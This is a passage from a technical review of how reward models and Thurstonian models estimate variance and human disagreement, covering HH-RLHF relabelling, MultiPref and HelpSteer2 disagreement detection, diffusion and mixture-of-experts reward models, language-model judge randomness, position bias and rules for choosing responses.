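The language-model experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers withheld the criterion from the reward model, so the criterion was hidden context. In the original data, the model could still infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human evaluators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

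The statistic r² measures hidden context across a whole dataset. It is the variance of the predicted means divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted item variance. A low r² means that much of the variation in value comes from something missing from the network's input.

| Training labels | r², mean-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
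| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

For both models, r² was lowest when the labels combined two criteria, so both detected the mixture. On the helpfulness labels, however, the share of variance attributed to hidden context was 11% with the mean-variance model and 37% with the categorical model. The categorical model was trained with a bonus for spread-out distributions, which may explain part of the gap.

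The researchers then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They scored each response by the mean of its predicted distribution and then by the 1% quantile, which penalises a high variance.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
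|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The variances carried some information about the conflict between the two criteria, because using them cut the number of harmful choices from 57 to 38 for the mean-variance model and from 60 to 25 for the categorical one. The improvement was smaller relative to Bradley-Terry, which made 47 harmful choices. Refusals tend to be shorter than answers that comply, so a simple penalty on length might also have reduced harmful choices.

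These results concern a conflict between two instructions, which the researchers created themselves and labelled partly with a language model. They don't show that people disagree about responses with a high σ.

### A standard for checking a variance

A developer needs several people's judgments of the same responses to show that a learned variance tracks disagreement, and must keep those judgments out of training. The variance should predict where people disagree better than simple alternatives do, such as the gap between the two mean rewards or the difference in length. The comparison with the gap matters because a Bradley-Terry model can also predict an even split, by giving two responses the same score.

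*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes ranking texts by how much people disagree about them from predicting the amount of disagreement. If people split 50:50, 70:30 and 90:10 on three texts and a model predicts 80:20, 85:15 and 95:5, the model ranks the texts correctly but underestimates the disagreement about each one.

Disagreement is hard to predict, even with models trained directly on people's ratings. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. The predicted variances also clustered in the middle, so the models understated the difference between texts people agreed on and texts they disagreed on.

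Part of the difficulty comes from having few votes. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a true split of 60:40 and half have 90:10, with four evaluators per pair. All four will agree on 16% of the 60:40 pairs, and they will disagree on 34% of the 90:10 pairs. Even a model that predicted every true split correctly would appear to make many mistakes.

Some datasets also remove disagreement before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If five evaluators gave scores of 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3, the filter would keep 3, 2 and 2, turning a divided vote into a unanimous one. Fang and colleagues took some of the soft labels for their anchored model from this dataset.

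### Detecting split votes

Zhang and colleagues come closest to meeting the standard. They obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 examples that the original release left out because of high disagreement. HelpSteer2's evaluators rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

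Strong disagreement was less common than the overall rates of 39% and 24% given earlier. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one evaluator who significantly preferred it. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the diverging pairs and coded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
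| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Refusals were another cause, mainly in MultiPref. Three of the researchers coded 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, with moderate agreement (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The coding supports this by showing how the responses differed, but only repeated judgments could show whether the disagreements persist.

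They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Their own mean-variance model uses the fixed cut points of 0.5 and 1.5 described earlier. It learns from the full distribution of graded answers, which contains information about variance that plain comparisons lack.

During training, the model sets the correlation ρ to the share of ties multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1, since people tend to value similar responses similarly. But people can call two very different responses equally good. If the constant is 1 and everyone calls a tie, ρ is 1 and the variance of the difference becomes (σA − σB)². This is zero whenever the standard deviations are equal, so large equal standard deviations fit the tie just as well as small equal ones.

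The test measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which evaluators agreed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the earlier example with equal numbers of 60:40 and 90:10 pairs, even scoring each pair by its true split would give an AUROC of only 0.76 for detecting any dissent among four votes.

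| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, plain comparisons | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, graded answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier trained on ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

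Bradley-Terry's disagreement score, the closeness of the two rewards, did slightly worse than guessing. Both mean-variance models did better than guessing. The classifier, which predicts how many evaluators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, did best on HelpSteer2. Its disagreement score multiplies the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings. The classifier learns from ratings of single responses, which provide information about the spread of each response's ratings that comparisons don't.

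The differences in AUROC are uncertain. If strongly divided pairs are as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, the test sets contain about 55 and 75 of them, and each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The gap between the two mean-variance models on HelpSteer2 (0.573 and 0.582) is far too small to show that either is better.

The model trained on plain comparisons, which uses the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, was barely more accurate than chance on MultiPref. Since σ grows when a model predicts the wrong winner, its variances may partly reflect its own errors.

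### Was it the variance that detected them?

The mean-variance models' disagreement score does not isolate the variances. Zhang and colleagues calculate

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They chose λ using 500 other pairs. Imagine one pair with a gap of 2 and standard deviations of 1.5 each, and another with a gap of 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.5 each. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 0.5 and −0.3, so the second pair looks more divisive. With λ = 1 they are −1 and −0.8, so the first does. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the gap or the standard deviations from the same network would do alone.

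The Bradley-Terry results suggest that the reward gap could predict disagreement better than it appears to. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks pairs in the wrong order more often than not, and reversing it turns 0.438 into 0.562. On MultiPref, treating a *large* reward gap as the sign of disagreement would therefore have beaten the mean-variance model trained on plain comparisons (0.549). Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a larger existing reward model, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, which becomes 0.600 when reversed, almost as good as the 0.615 of the model trained on graded answers.

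A plausible reason for the reversal is that evaluators can disagree strongly only if the responses are noticeably different, and such responses often get different rewards. Choosing the direction after seeing the test results inflates the reversed score, but a developer could have chosen it using the same 500 pairs that determined λ. On HelpSteer2, reversing the Bradley-Terry scores gives at most 0.518, so the mean-variance models keep their advantage there.

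Length is the other obvious baseline, since it was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. A word count alone would pick out the two necklace answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report a length baseline.

Some training choices also affected the size of the variances. To keep training stable, the researchers added 0.1 to every predicted σ and replaced the normal curve Φ(x) with the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^−x). This logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1 for the standard normal, so the fitted σ values understate the spread that the model assumes. This doesn't affect the ranking of pairs by σ, but the values can't be read as standard deviations.

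Zhang and colleagues also used their classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 highest-scoring prompts, they found 21 that led some models to comply and others to refuse, and eight that were underspecified. Both are plausible sources of disagreement, but the researchers collected no votes on these prompts and gave no comparable count for randomly chosen ones, so it's hard to know how much the classifier helped.

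### Comparing whole distributions

A single normal distribution can't represent the two opposing camps described earlier. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by adapting the method behind many image generators. The network starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a reward for a given prompt and response. Rewards from 32 runs, each starting with different noise, together form a predicted distribution that can take any shape.

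The researchers trained two versions. The first learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The second learned from 273,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. These pairs had no ratings, so the researchers gave each preferred response a fixed reward and each rejected one a reward 1 lower. Any spread in the second version's rewards for a response must come from the network's difficulty in predicting which response won, unless similar responses won some comparisons and lost others.

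Wang and colleagues compared the first version's predictions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings that Zhang and colleagues had released. They used three measures of distance between the predicted and actual distributions, where lower is better. One of these, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of rating points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual ones. One baseline, the global prior, predicted the same distribution of ratings for every response, and another predicted a single rating for each response.

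| Quality and method | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, global prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness, single rating | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, global prior | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness, single rating | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

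The diffusion model was best on every measure for helpfulness. For correctness, it lost to the global prior on two of the three.

If the training data contained none of these ratings, this is a real test against several people's judgments. But it tests the predicted average and the predicted spread together. Suppose three people rate one response 3, 4 and 4 and another 0, 1 and 1. A model that predicts a high average for the first and a low one for the second will easily beat the global prior, even if it assigns both the same spread. A comparison with a model that has the same averages but one fixed spread for all responses would isolate the effect of the spread, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

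### Do several peaks appear where people split?

Wang and colleagues also checked the shape of the distributions. They counted a prediction as having several peaks if its rewards fell into separate regions of the 0-to-4 rating scale. For helpfulness, this happened for:

- 37.6% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point.
- 55.5% of responses whose ratings differed by two points or more.
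- 63.2% of responses with both low and high ratings.

The results for correctness were almost the same (37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%). The trend is in the right direction, and it is the most direct evidence here that a reward model's predicted spread tracks human disagreement.

The presence of several predicted peaks is still a weak signal of disagreement. Helpfulness ratings differed by two points or more for 43% of all responses and for about 53% of those with several predicted peaks. As a yes-or-no detector of such differences, the presence of several peaks has an AUROC of 0.59. Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance models had similar results on HelpSteer2, although they were detecting a different kind of disagreement.

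The human ratings don't establish that there were separate camps either. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in 28% of the helpfulness ratings, but HelpSteer2 has only three to five evaluators per response, so gaps between ratings can appear by chance. Suppose opinions of a response have a single peak, with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choosing the ratings from 0 to 4. If three people are picked at random, their ratings will still have a gap, as in 1, 3 and 3, about 40% of the time.

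The shape of the predicted distributions also depends on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt and response influence each step away from random noise. A value of 1 follows the learned distribution, and higher values exaggerate the influence of the text. Wang and colleagues used 7 because it gave the highest score on RewardBench v2 (65.6%, compared with 57.6% at a value of 1). They chose this value for how well the model picked better responses, so the peaks it produces may not match the distribution the network learned from people's ratings.

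### Disagreement as a mixture of experts

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset, presents a reward model that represents disagreement separately from variance. It attaches eight small output layers, called experts, to a frozen language model. Each expert gives every response its own mean and standard deviation σ, and a further layer, the router, sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. Differences between the experts are supposed to represent differences of opinion, while σ is supposed to represent the model's own uncertainty.

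Zhou and colleagues trained PRISM on Preference-700K, a large collection of preference pairs, and on two smaller datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR. HelpSteer2 contains scores for five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. RPR is a synthetic dataset in which every pair has two possible contexts that lead to opposite preferences.

On RPR, some experts consistently preferred the responses that others rejected. This shows that the method can find a strong conflict in the data, but RPR's designers had put a reversal into every pair. No such opposition appeared on HelpSteer2, where the experts' preferences were positively correlated within clusters. Zhou and colleagues read this as specialisation in compatible qualities. The result does not show that HelpSteer2's evaluators agreed, because the experiment used scores for different qualities to imitate inconsistent evaluators.

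PRISM was slightly more accurate than MiCRo, an earlier mixture model trained on the same data (79.1% against 78.3% on HelpSteer2, and 83.2% against 82.2% on RPR). But a model can predict which response people prefer even if its variances don't track how much people disagree.

Zhou and colleagues compared σ on familiar and unfamiliar data. Its average was 25% higher on RewardBench, which PRISM had not trained on, than on HelpSteer2. This fits their interpretation of σ as ignorance, as does their analysis of training, in which σ grows whenever an expert predicts the wrong winner. But the two datasets differ in many ways besides familiarity, and comparisons within each prompt don't put σ on a common scale across prompts.

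PRISM's formula doesn't fix that scale. During the first stage of training, an expert's probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = (μA − μB) / √(1 + 0.39 × (σA² + σB²))

A gap of 1 with a total variance of 1 gives a probability of 70%, and so does a gap of 2 with a total variance of 11.6.

If the experts represent differences of opinion, they should favour different responses more often on MultiPref pairs where the four evaluators disagreed than on pairs where they all agreed. Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for either the experts or σ.

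## What does an item's variance mean when the judge is a language model?

When many people vote on a pair of responses, part of the fitted variance may come from disagreement between them. If the judge is a single language model, researchers can ask it the same question many times without letting it see its earlier answers. All the answers then come from one evaluator, as in Thurstone's Case I, so any item variance in a Thurstonian model fitted to them must come from something other than disagreement between evaluators.

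### Where the randomness comes from

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next, and then picks one at random. Higher logits make a token more likely, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is exactly a choice between latent values. Each token's latent value is its logit plus Gumbel noise, and the temperature sets the scale of the noise. If the model must answer "A" or "B" with one token, and τ is the temperature:

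P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−((uA − uB) / τ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which both options have the same amount of noise, so neither has its own variance within a single prompt.

A Case III fit to many prompts can still produce unequal variances. The logits depend on the whole prompt, including the other option and the order of the two, so the logit gap between A and C may not equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Because Case III assumes independence, it can fit these discrepancies only by giving the items different variances.

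The proof applies to a single token. A model that reasons before it answers may reason differently each time, so its valuation of an option could actually fluctuate.

### A mean and a variance for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Case III to study whether language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt at a temperature of 1, and combined the answers into one proportion.

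The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking the model about all of them would take a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues therefore began with random pairs, fitted the means and variances, and then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. This method ranks outcomes efficiently but measures variances poorly, because two outcomes with equal means are each chosen half the time whatever their variances are.

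The fitted model predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. Larger language models also made fewer circular choices, and for the largest, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. This is good evidence of a consistent ranking but weak evidence about the variances. The accuracy measure counts a prediction as correct if it gives the right option a probability above 50%, and whether it does so depends only on which mean is larger. If a language model chose X 90% of the time, predictions of 90% and 54% would both count as correct.

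Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, wording, option labels and temperature, and found that the results were highly correlated. These checks all compared the means.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same model with a design better suited to measuring variances. It covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers per pair, which is ample data to estimate the model's 286 unknowns. But it measures the fit by the same kind of accuracy, so it doesn't test the variances either.

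### Does an even split mean indifference?

In an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, several readers objected that the order of the options often mattered more than their content. One reader asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between receiving $30 and saving a person from a terminal illness. The model chose the money 68% of the time when saving the person was listed first, but chose saving the person 99.999% of the time when that option was listed second.

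The logits suggest a strong preference for the life, even though its probability of being chosen, averaged over the two orders, is only 66%. Its logit is 0.75 below the other option's when it comes first and 11.5 above when it comes second. If position adds a fixed bonus to the second option's logit, the bonus is 6.1, and without it the life leads by 5.4, enough to win 99.5% of the time.

These figures are unreliable. One of the paper's authors tried the prompt and got the life as the answer more than 95% of the time. When the reader repeated it, the probabilities switched between about 60:40 for the money and 90:10 for the life. The same prompt may not produce the same logits each time when a company runs the model on its own servers.

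"Utility Engineering" mainly argues that models express indifference by favoring a position. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted model better at predicting held-out choices.

This shows that a model can have a strong order effect and still have meaningful preferences, but not that an even split means indifference. A fixed bonus for "A" would produce the same pattern with the car, because it would outweigh a small preference but not a large one. Removing such a bonus would improve predictions too. An even split would then show only that the preference is weaker than the bonus.

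Another reader defended the fit by arguing that order effects are simply one source of variance. That is consistent with Thurstone, who left the cause of the fluctuations open. But a position bonus belongs to a place in the prompt, and Case III has to attribute it to the items. Suppose three outcomes are 3 logits apart, so that the best leads the worst by 6, and the option listed first always gets a bonus of 5:

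- **Best against middle, or middle against worst:** the better outcome wins 99.97% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, an average of 56%.
- **Best against worst:** the better outcome wins almost always when it comes first and 73% of the time when it comes second, an average of 87%.

The corresponding z-values are 0.15, 0.15 and 1.11, so the first two don't add up to the third. If the best and worst outcomes have equal variances, Adams and Messick's formula gives the middle one a variance 26 times theirs. Yet the language model treats all three outcomes the same way. The middle one appears more variable only because both of its comparisons are close enough for the bonus to dominate.

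The same reader cited a chart in the paper as evidence that variance falls as models grow. That chart shows how much utilities differ between similarly capable models, not how much an item's utility varies within one model.

### What rewording changes

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between lives by fitting a curve to the mean utilities of saving different numbers of people. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

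A reader re-ran the experiment with the released code and then spelled out the cost of each choice. Instead of only stating that 500 people in one group are saved, an option now added that 600 people in the other group die. The exchange rates moved much closer to one:

| GPT-4o exchange rate | Original wording, re-run | Cost spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
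| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order. On a logarithmic scale, which matches the fitted curve, the first difference shrank by about 70% and the second by about 80%.

A co-author replied that the original prompts asked which piece of news the model would rather hear, while the new wording described different states of the world, so he would not expect identical utilities. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome ruled out the other, and that the models have no single utility function. He added that letting the models reason first also moved the exchange rates much closer to one.

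There is therefore good evidence that rankings are stable, but the critics also have good evidence that the strength of a preference depends on the wording. This means the researcher's choice of wordings partly determines the estimated item variances. Ten repeats of one wording reveal none of the variation between wordings. Pooling several wordings would add that variation to the data, and a Case III fit could attribute it to particular items.

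### One ordering or several?

A language model might also switch between different ways of ranking the items. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven models and four sets of 50 items: jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

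Chawla and colleagues found more violations of strong transitivity than a single ordering with equal noise could explain, even when wording and order were fixed. Their conclusion that no single set of scores can account for the choices, "however noisy", is too strong because their test assumes that every item has the same noise. Case III guarantees only moderate transitivity, so unequal variances could explain some of the violations.

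Cycles are a more serious problem for Case III, which can produce them only through sampling error. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 items form 19,600 triads, so a single example picked from the results is weak evidence against Case III.

Their alternative is a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. In the mixture, each answer comes from one of these models, drawn at random, and is either a coin toss or a choice based on that model's scores. When the researchers held out all the answers for some pairs, the mixture usually predicted them as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The researchers did not compare the mixture with Case III, so it is unclear how much of the gain unequal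 variances could have provided.

The two explanations overlap, since an item whose rank changes from one ordering to another will appear to have a large variance. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8% of the triads that included Denver, compared with 5.7% overall. A large fitted variance for Denver would reflect the model's inconsistent ranking of one city. Chawla and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

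### Two questions, two scales

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts of money instead of choices. They described a traveller's or tenant's preferences to each model, then asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another. If a model uses the same dollar values for both questions, its answers to the second can be calculated from its answers to the first.

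Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. The researchers separated each answer into three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting set of dollar values, a persistent discrepancy for that question, and noise that changes from call to call. Averaging more calls reduces only the noise.

Five of the six models failed the consistency test in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth failed in four. The typical discrepancy was 2–6% of the offer price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

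A Case III model has no separate term for persistent discrepancies. If similar discrepancies affect choices, their effects end up in the fitted means and variances, and repeating the same questions won't remove them. They also matter for reward models that combine comparisons with model-generated anchor labels, which assume that both kinds of judgment share one scale. Ford and colleagues did not test judgments of chatbot responses, where the discrepancies could be larger or smaller.

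### Fixing every variance at one

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on invented documents makes its preferences less consistent. They collected 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and, instead of estimating item variances, fixed every standard deviation at 1 (Case V). They measured decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. Decisiveness is 0 if every pair splits evenly and 1 if every choice is certain.

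Llama-3.3-70B's average decisiveness was 0.85 before the training, which corresponds to choosing the favoured item about 92% of the time. It fell to 0.42 (about 71%) when the researchers trained the finished chatbot directly, and to 0.73 (about 87%) when they trained an earlier version and transferred the changes.

Case V is adequate for this purpose, because a general loss of decisiveness shows up as smaller gaps between the means. But it can't show whether the training made some items more ambiguous than others. Nutter and colleagues assumed equal variances without testing that assumption, so their results are not evidence that the variances are equal.

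### Reward models trained on a language model's labels

Developers often use a language model instead of human evaluators to label the comparisons for a reward model. When a mean-variance reward model is trained on these labels, the variance it learns can come from any of the sources above or from the reward model's own errors.

Even the temperature can change the result. If a language model picks one response 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will pick it 90% of the time at 0.5. The soft label moves closer to 1 although the responses are the same. At a temperature of zero, averaging over the two presentation orders can only give a label of 0, one half or 1.

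Position effects could make the learned variance misleading. Position effects produce even splits mainly when the language model detects little difference between two responses. People may show the opposite pattern, since strongly divided pairs in MultiPref tended to have larger reward gaps. A reward model could therefore learn that similar responses are contentious and miss the ones that divide people.

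Developers who can read the logits can partly correct this by averaging the logit gaps from the two orders instead of the probabilities, which cancels a fixed bonus. In the example with three outcomes, the averaged gaps are 3, 3 and 6. Because the two smaller gaps sum to the largest, the middle outcome no longer needs a large variance. Buchanan and Foster found that position can change the value a model attaches to an option, and that adding a clearly inferior third option can change the strength of preference between the other two. Averaging over orders would not correct the effect of the third option.

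Better labels still can't supply human disagreement that the language model doesn't reproduce. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. The main ordering, with a weight of 59%, favored protecting children and pregnant women. A second, with a weight of 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the main human one, so its answers would contain no evidence of the second for a reward model to learn from.

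Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model from the same family, had more than one ordering, but its two main ones matched neither of these human orderings. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Combining their labels would produce plenty of variance, but that variance would measure how much the two models differ. Only votes from people could show whether the same items divide people.

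## Does modelling variance change which responses are chosen?

A developer may care more about whether using a variance leads to better responses than about what the variance represents. A mean-variance reward model gives each candidate response a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the developer has to decide how to combine them. Different rules for combining them can lead to different choices of response.

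### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a language model writes ten responses to a prompt, and their latent values are independent. Nine of the values have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The tenth has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

The erratic response beats each rival 47.5% of the time, since the z-value is −0.2 / √(9 + 1) = −0.063. But it has the highest latent value of the ten responses about 29% of the time, compared with about 8% for each rival. It also has the lowest about 34% of the time.

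Raising the erratic response's mean to 0.5 changes the choice under only one of three rules:

| Rule | Choice if the erratic mean is 0 | Choice if the erratic mean is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | A rival | The erratic response |
| Highest probability of being the best | The erratic response (29%) | The erratic response (35%) |
| Highest r − λs, with λ = 1 | A rival (−0.8 against −3) | A rival (−0.8 against −2.5) |

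If the erratic response has a mean of 0.5, the penalty rule rejects it whenever λ is above 0.15. A Bradley-Terry model can't offer these options because it has only one number per response. If the erratic response had a mean of 0 and people compared all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model would rank that response last because it would have the lowest share of wins.

Whether to choose the response most likely to be best or the one with the highest mean depends on the source of the variance. If the variance comes from persistent disagreement between people, a response's probability of being best is the share of people who like it most. Choosing the high-variance response would then please the largest group, but 25% of people would value it below −2, compared with 1.4% for a rival. If the variance is only noise within each evaluator, a high draw reflects a passing mood, and the response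 with the highest mean is the natural choice.

If the variance represents uncertainty in the model's estimates, the best rule for choosing a response depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who is collecting new votes benefits from trying responses that might be the best. Thompson sampling does this by drawing one value for each response and picking the one with the highest draw. Using the same method to answer a user may produce a bad answer.

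### Why a large spread wins

An item can be the most likely to win overall without being favoured in any pair. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2018) proved in *Leading the Field* that this happens whenever three or more independent normal items have the same mean but different standard deviations. The larger an item's standard deviation, the more likely it is to be the best, even though each item has an even chance of beating any other.

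For three items, they give the exact probability that item 1 is the best:

p₁ = arccos( −σ₁² / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)(σ₁² + σ₃²)) ) / 2π

When three items have the same mean but standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, the most variable item is best 43% of the time and each of the others 29%.

An average performance beats one rival about half the time but rarely beats several at once. A response that always scores exactly at the shared mean beats nine independent rivals only once in 512 attempts. A response with an enormous spread beats them all almost half the time, because it scores either far above them or far below them. Scoring far below them is no worse than narrowly missing first place, because only the best response is chosen.

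Evans and colleagues illustrate this with schools. Small schools have more variable average test scores, so they are more likely to top a league table even if their pupils are no better, and also more likely to come last.

The theorem assumes equal means, but a large spread can offset a considerably lower mean. If the erratic response's mean were 2.4 units below its rivals', it would lose 78% of its comparisons with each of them but still be about as likely as any of them to be the best of the ten.

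### Which uses survive the missing information?

As explained earlier, predicted choices don't change if r becomes c × r + b and s becomes c × s, with a separate b and positive c for each prompt. The penalty rule then gives:

(c × r + b) − λ(c × s) = c × (r − λs) + b

Every response's score undergoes the same shift and stretch, so the ranking stays the same. The highest mean and the highest probability of being the best also survive. Other uses do not:

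- **A fixed cut-off on s.** Suppose a developer sends any response with a standard deviation above 2 to a human reviewer. One of the earlier capital-city answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, well below the cut-off, but setting c to 10 for that prompt puts it above.
- **A comparison of s across prompts.** The same change alters this too.
- **The balance between reward and the KL penalty.** In policy optimisation, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually β times a measure of distance called the KL divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 73%. Setting c to 3 raises that to 95%.

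Penalising the variance by scoring responses with r − λs² also fails, because the ranking can change with the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies r by c but s² by c². For example, with λ = 0.5, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.5, and one with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.58. If all rewards are halved, the scores become 0.375 and 0.295, so the first response now ranks higher.

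Even ranking responses by r − λs, the mean minus λ standard deviations, is reliable only if the data determine the ratios between the standard deviations, which a single pair per prompt does not do. Suppose one response wins a vote 60:40. Standard deviations of 2 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser fit this vote if the winner's mean is 0.52 higher. With λ = 1 and the loser's mean set to zero, the loser scores −0.5 and the winner scores −1.48. Swapping the two standard deviations fits the vote equally well but gives the winner the higher score.

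The trade between variance and correlation is a deeper problem, because it remains even when people compare many responses to each prompt. Two equivalent descriptions of the earlier items A and B, whose means were 1.2 and 1, gave them variances of 4 and 0.25 or the reverse. With λ = 0.5, the scores are:

| Description | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A varies more | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | B |
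| B varies more | 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 | 1 − 1 = 0 | A |

No comparison or ranking of these items could show which choice is right. Choosing the response with the highest mean, or the one most likely to be the best, gives A under both descriptions (A is the best with probability about 53%). Those two rules depend only on differences between latent values, while the penalty rule needs each response's own variance, which judgments against fixed thresholds can supply.

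### Quantiles instead of a normal curve

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used an early alternative that estimates spread from ratings. Dorka trained a model on scores for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and code readability, from eight datasets. For each quality, the model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, so the distribution doesn't have to be normal.

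Each quantile has its own loss. For the 5% quantile, the loss is 0.05 when the prediction is one unit too low and 0.95 when it is one unit too high. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the actual scores fall below the prediction. A second network then takes the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each quality.

The scores all range from 0 to 1, so the spread is in the same unit for every prompt. But the spread can come from different responses that look alike to the network and received different scores, so it does not directly measure disagreement. Dorka suggests training on conflicting ratings of the same response as future work.

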